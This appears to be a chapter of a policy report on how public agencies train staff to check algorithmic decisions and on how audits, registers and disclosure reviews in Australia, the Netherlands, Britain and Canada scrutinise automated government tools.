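Knowing the work seems to help staff resist bad advice from an AI, but only partly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and participants saw only that suggestion, tutors got 66% of the questions wrong, against 75.5% for the public. The two groups did not differ significantly without any suggestion, so the tutors' advantage apparently lay in resisting bad advice. That advantage was no longer significant when the AI gave its reasoning in words alone.

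Another recent experiment shows the limits of asking people about their own skills. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 participants played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both had heard about its limitations. A person who feels more literate may still not notice that a summary leaves out a detention. Qazi's study of doctors doesn't show whether training helps either, because all of them had taken an AI course and there was no untrained group to compare them with.

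Reduced trust is also a poor goal by itself. Suppose staff review every result of a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, and that before training they correct 40% of its errors and reverse 5% of its correct results. After a course full of stories about serious algorithmic failures, they correct 60% of the errors but reverse 15% of the correct results. The share of wrong decisions rises from 7.75% to 16.25%. A trainer who counted only the corrected errors would wrongly conclude that the course had improved decisions.

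None of these experiments tested whether trained caseworkers treated real claimants differently on the job, or whether the effect lasted through six months of heavy workloads. An agency could find out fairly cheaply, because it can seldom train everyone at once. It could choose at random who trains first, add closed cases with known answers to everyone's queue, and compare the two groups before the second takes the course. It should count both the justified flags that staff wrongly dismissed and the false ones they let through, and repeat the count six months later.

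### Help for staff, or a burden on them

The idea behind laws that require training, such as Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, is reasonable. An official who can say that 86% of flags are wrong is in a much stronger position to refuse an instruction than one who only feels uneasy. Without some obligation, many employers will do little. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees reported that there was no formal training, that staff taught themselves or copied colleagues, and that one AI policy was long, full of jargon and hard to find.

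The objection is that a duty to train staff can shift the institution's problem onto them. The agency chose the tool, the threshold and the workload, but once Daniel has a certificate, the agency can say that he knew the risks. A course also costs less than a second caseworker and produces an attendance record that looks good after a failure. The same interviewees spoke of a "liability mismatch" between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act.

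In October 2026 the IOPC warned British police chiefs that staff who believed they were doing the right thing could be investigated for misconduct, and possibly dismissed, because they "don't know or understand what's allowed". Its director general, Rachel Watson, put the burden mainly on the forces, which she said need clear, regularly updated policies and training in how to apply AI. That seems right, but the misconduct process she described still begins with the individual.

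What the employer has told staff matters. The IOPC (2026) is investigating allegations that a detective in Derbyshire used AI to assess risk and justify decisions, and entered sensitive case data. The force had authorised Copilot in May 2025 on condition that nobody entered such data. If the allegations are true and the detective knew the condition, the case is very different from that of a council worker whose employer offered no approved tool and had a policy that staff could hardly find or understand.

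Training helps staff who have the time and authority to use it, but becomes a burden when it is offered as a substitute for that time and authority. Employers should not discipline staff for missing kinds of error they were never taught to look for or had no time to find. Managers and buyers should take the training first, because they can change everyone else's working conditions. An agency that trains 500 caseworkers but none of the people who bought the tool has probably started with the wrong group.

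### What affected people can be expected to know

Claimants are responsible for the facts they provide. An agency can fairly expect them to report their income truthfully, read a short letter, and reply within a reasonable time if they are well enough. It can't expect them to know that a tool exists or how often it is wrong. Even a claimant trained in statistics can't work out the share of false flags from her own letter.

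Whether people should have to spot mistakes in their records is less obvious, and depends on how the agency presents those records. Liam would have recognised a wrong figure for the fortnight in which he lost his job, but he had no reason to dispute a correct annual total. A cleaner knows what she earned last month and whom she worked for, so the letter should ask about her monthly earnings and her employers.

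Some people can't manage even this, perhaps because they are in hospital, have no internet access, or read another language. Public advice on "AI literacy for citizens" won't reach most of them in time, and a campaign that tells people to question algorithms is not much use to someone who doesn't know that an algorithm was used to select her. An agency can do more good by testing the letter. It could give a draft to ten claimants and ask each what they think they are accused of and what they have to do next. If three of them think they have been charged with fraud, the agency should rewrite the letter.

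## Audits of what institutions check and disclose

A claimant can't question a tool she has never heard of, but auditors, ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners can question it for her if the institution discloses enough for them to start. Governments rely on four main instruments for this scrutiny. An algorithm register is a public list of the tools an institution uses, with a short description of each. A published impact assessment sets out one tool's likely effects. The institution writes both documents itself. An audit office, which examines public administration on parliament's behalf, can inspect internal records and test controls. An information commissioner can check whether agencies publish what the law requires.

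### The Australian disclosure review

In January 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, released *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. OAIC staff examined the websites of 23 federal agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions to see whether a member of the public could find out, with fairly simple searches, if an agency actually did so.

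Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine referred to automation, for example in a data strategy, without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. No agency had published guidelines or policies on how it automates decisions. One referred to a governance policy, but the reviewers couldn't find it on the agency's website.

Some of the 19 agencies may never have used their authority to automate decisions, and the OAIC didn't ask whether they had. It looked for outside evidence, such as media articles. The text of its report says that two agencies probably automate decisions without disclosing it, but its table of results shows three. The other 16 or 17 may have had nothing to disclose. The review is good evidence that the public can't tell whether these agencies automate decisions, but it only weakly indicates how much automation goes undisclosed.

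One regulator stated on its website that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The OAIC found from other documents that a program calculates fees in the regulator's online portal. The statement may well be true, since a fee calculator isn't AI, but a reader would probably conclude that people do all the work. An agency running Robodebt could have made the same statement, because Robodebt's formula wasn't AI either. The OAIC therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning, and list the decisions they use it for, with examples.

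Even the four agencies that disclosed using algorithms in decisions were unclear about how they used them. The Ombudsman later found that one of the four, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, had not adequately explained its aged care tool to the public. People may therefore be unable to check a decision even when the agency is among the most open in the country.

The agencies have a partial excuse, because the OAIC's guidelines, which it is now revising, did not mention automated decisions. But the Freedom of Information Act already required agencies to publish the rules they use in decisions about the public. Under the Act, nobody should suffer because of an unpublished rule if knowing about it would have let them lawfully avoid the harm. This applies to Liam, who could have sent payslips if he had known that a program would spread his wages over the whole year. But he would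 have had to discover the unpublished rule before he could use this protection.

### A register entry and the caseworker's final say

Caseworkers in a Dutch city use a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies the written rules and doesn't learn from data. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the city's register entry for Avola with eight people: four municipal staff, two staff from the municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations.

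The entry lists the data Avola uses, the laws it applies and how to complain. The city also assures readers that Avola makes no decisions automatically and that the caseworker has the final say. For the impact assessments on data protection and fundamental rights, the city wrote only "Yes".

An outsider can verify some of this by reading the laws, trying the complaints procedure, and checking whether a tool mentioned in a claimant's letter is in the register. But she can't verify that caseworkers have the final say. One civil society participant observed that the register entry can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, or reluctant to write a justification that quality assurance staff will then examine.

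The municipality let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment behind the "Yes". They found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights, but they found no error figures either. In response to a question about how the city measured errors, someone had written that errors happen but "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Nobody can know that errors are marginal without counting them. De Troya and colleagues think the city probably lacked the expertise or resources to do the assessment properly.

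They also worked out how a mistake could get past every safeguard. Suppose a government database holds an old address for a claimant. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong fact, and the caseworker accepts the result because the program "implements the law". The claimant complains, and the municipality passes the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compares complaints, the same fault can affect other claimants for years. This sequence is hypothetical, and a study of eight participants can't show how often anything like it happens, but it shows what an auditor should check.

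A register entry could include facts that outsiders can test. Rosa's agency might write: "Last year our model flagged 500 claims. Caseworkers cleared 50 and refused 450. Other staff re-examined 100 randomly chosen refusals and found that 80 of the claimants were honest." No agency would volunteer such an entry, so the rules for registers would have to require the figures.

Registers also need a clearer intended audience. De Troya and colleagues note that Rotterdam's municipal auditors couldn't tell who the city's register was meant to inform. Rosa is unlikely to browse one while her rent is overdue, but her lawyer or an ombudsman might. They can use error rates and test reports that would be of little help to her. Compiling a register can also benefit the institution, because staff have to find out which tools they have.

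Britain's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template the government made compulsory for central departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January. A few good disclosures can still be useful. For example, outsiders can use the referral rates in the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, unlike a bare "Yes", to argue that its Universal Credit advances model is unfair.

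### What Canada publishes about visa triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The system automatically finds some applicants eligible, and an officer then checks whether there is another reason to keep them out. Only officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the model's rules or analysis.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared two documents IRCC has published about the system with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The first document, the impact assessment, has 65 questions about risk, but only nine ask for a long written answer. IRCC's answers put the system at level II, for moderate and reversible effects, and rate its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and logs of overrides, but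 much of this material isn't public.

The second document is a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. It identifies the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The reviewers praised the approach as clear and suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. That was sensible, but the explanation is available mainly to people inside the government. The impact assessment gives little detail about which facts the model uses or what makes an application complex.

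Visa applicants try to fill gaps in what institutions disclose by comparing cases. This can show them what happened to people like them, but not why. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five forums, about 5% of which fell into groups specifically about visitor visas. One person described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover and reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter called his finances insufficient, and the poster asked whether that was true. Others answered questions like this by suggesting property papers or a letter from an employer. Applicants also wondered whether an American visa or a particular passport would speed things up.

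They also compare waiting times. In one discussion, the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to around 400, while one applicant had received an answer after 270. A pregnant woman due in November wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would harm their later applications. Even if IRCC reversed a refusal in January, her parents would have missed the birth.

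The posts are not a representative sample, because people whose applications went smoothly have less reason to write. They also reveal little about the model. Only officers refuse applications, so a puzzling refusal letter may have nothing to do with triage. The study also can't show that triage delayed anyone, but it shows convincingly that the published documents don't answer the questions applicants ask.

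IRCC has a reason to keep some criteria secret. If it announced that C$3,000 was enough, some applicants would borrow C$3,000 for a week. But it could disclose whether the model uses nationality, and how long each group of applications waits, without helping anyone cheat. The waiting times for each group matter because an overall average can mislead. Suppose half of all applications are simple and take 60 days, and half are complicated and take 300. If automation cuts the simple ones to 10 days, the average falls from 180 days to 155, although the complicated ones still take 300.

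### Three of nine Dutch algorithms

An audit office can examine the systems behind documents like these. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) covered simple and complex tools. Irrgang (2021) had already explained in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit, on conference Better Algorithms* that the court's auditors look at governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls, and consider ethics under each heading.

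Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. One helps decide whether a person is medically fit to drive, one matches traffic fines to number plates, and one checks benefit payments. The driving tool makes some decisions automatically, so an agency can evidently automate a serious decision and still meet the court's standard.

Among other failures, the police didn't check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The office responsible for identity data couldn't independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. It had outsourced the algorithm's development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to their algorithm and its data.

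Three out of nine therefore measures how well organisations control their tools, not how often the tools are right. A housing benefit program may calculate every payment correctly even though too many employees can open its database, and a well-documented tool may misjudge people. Nine algorithms are also too few to represent the whole Dutch government. The audit was useful because it identified faults someone could fix. The minister for digitisation promised to act on them, but the court found the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

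### Tools that no register lists

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations to list the AI systems they used or had used, and they reported 433 (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). For more than half of these systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system was performing as expected, in some cases because nobody had set a goal beforehand.

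Only 5% of the systems, about 22, were in the national algorithm register. This figure overstates the problem because, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, organisations don't have to register every AI system, and about two-thirds of those on the list mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text. But the organisations assess the risk of their own systems, and the court warned that they have an incentive to choose the lowest category, which brings the fewest duties. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still too slow, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

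The court's own list has gaps too. It relied on what organisations reported and excluded military and national security systems, as the court explained in a presentation (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). Organisations wouldn't report tools that their managers don't know about, such as the public chatbots into which British council staff secretly paste case notes. Because the court asked about AI, it could also have missed a spreadsheet with a harmful formula. To find unregistered tools, auditors could start with payments to software companies, or collect letters that claimants have received and ask the agency how it produced each one.

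### What people expect, and whether anyone checks it

In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *How do people feel about AI?*, a representative survey of about 4,000 adults in Britain. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulations, and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision. People can want a human to appeal to without wanting an official to sign every decision, so a telephone line staffed by people who can correct mistakes might satisfy more claimants than Daniel's signature on a refusal.

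*Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (Wallace, 2026) presents the position of several Australian disability advocacy groups and is not a survey of disabled people. The groups want software only to advise officials, who must be free to accept, ignore or override its output. They also want agencies to ask whether a person understands the explanation of a tool, and not to let the tool decide the case if the person doesn't. This would protect some people from a process they can't follow. But if the rule applied to every program, someone with an intellectual disability could wait weeks for an official to work out a payment that a simple calculator would have got right.

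The groups' call for annual independent audits is easier to support, especially if the auditors examine the human review. Neither the Australian reviewers, who searched websites, nor the Dutch auditors, who tested controls and collected lists, reported how well officials judge a tool's output. An auditor could pick closed cases at random, including some in which the official agreed with the tool, and have experienced caseworkers decide them again without seeing the tool's output. She should also check the log to see how long each file was open. If Daniel approved 30 flags in 20 minutes, he did not have the final say in any useful sense, even if his agency wrote in the register that he did.
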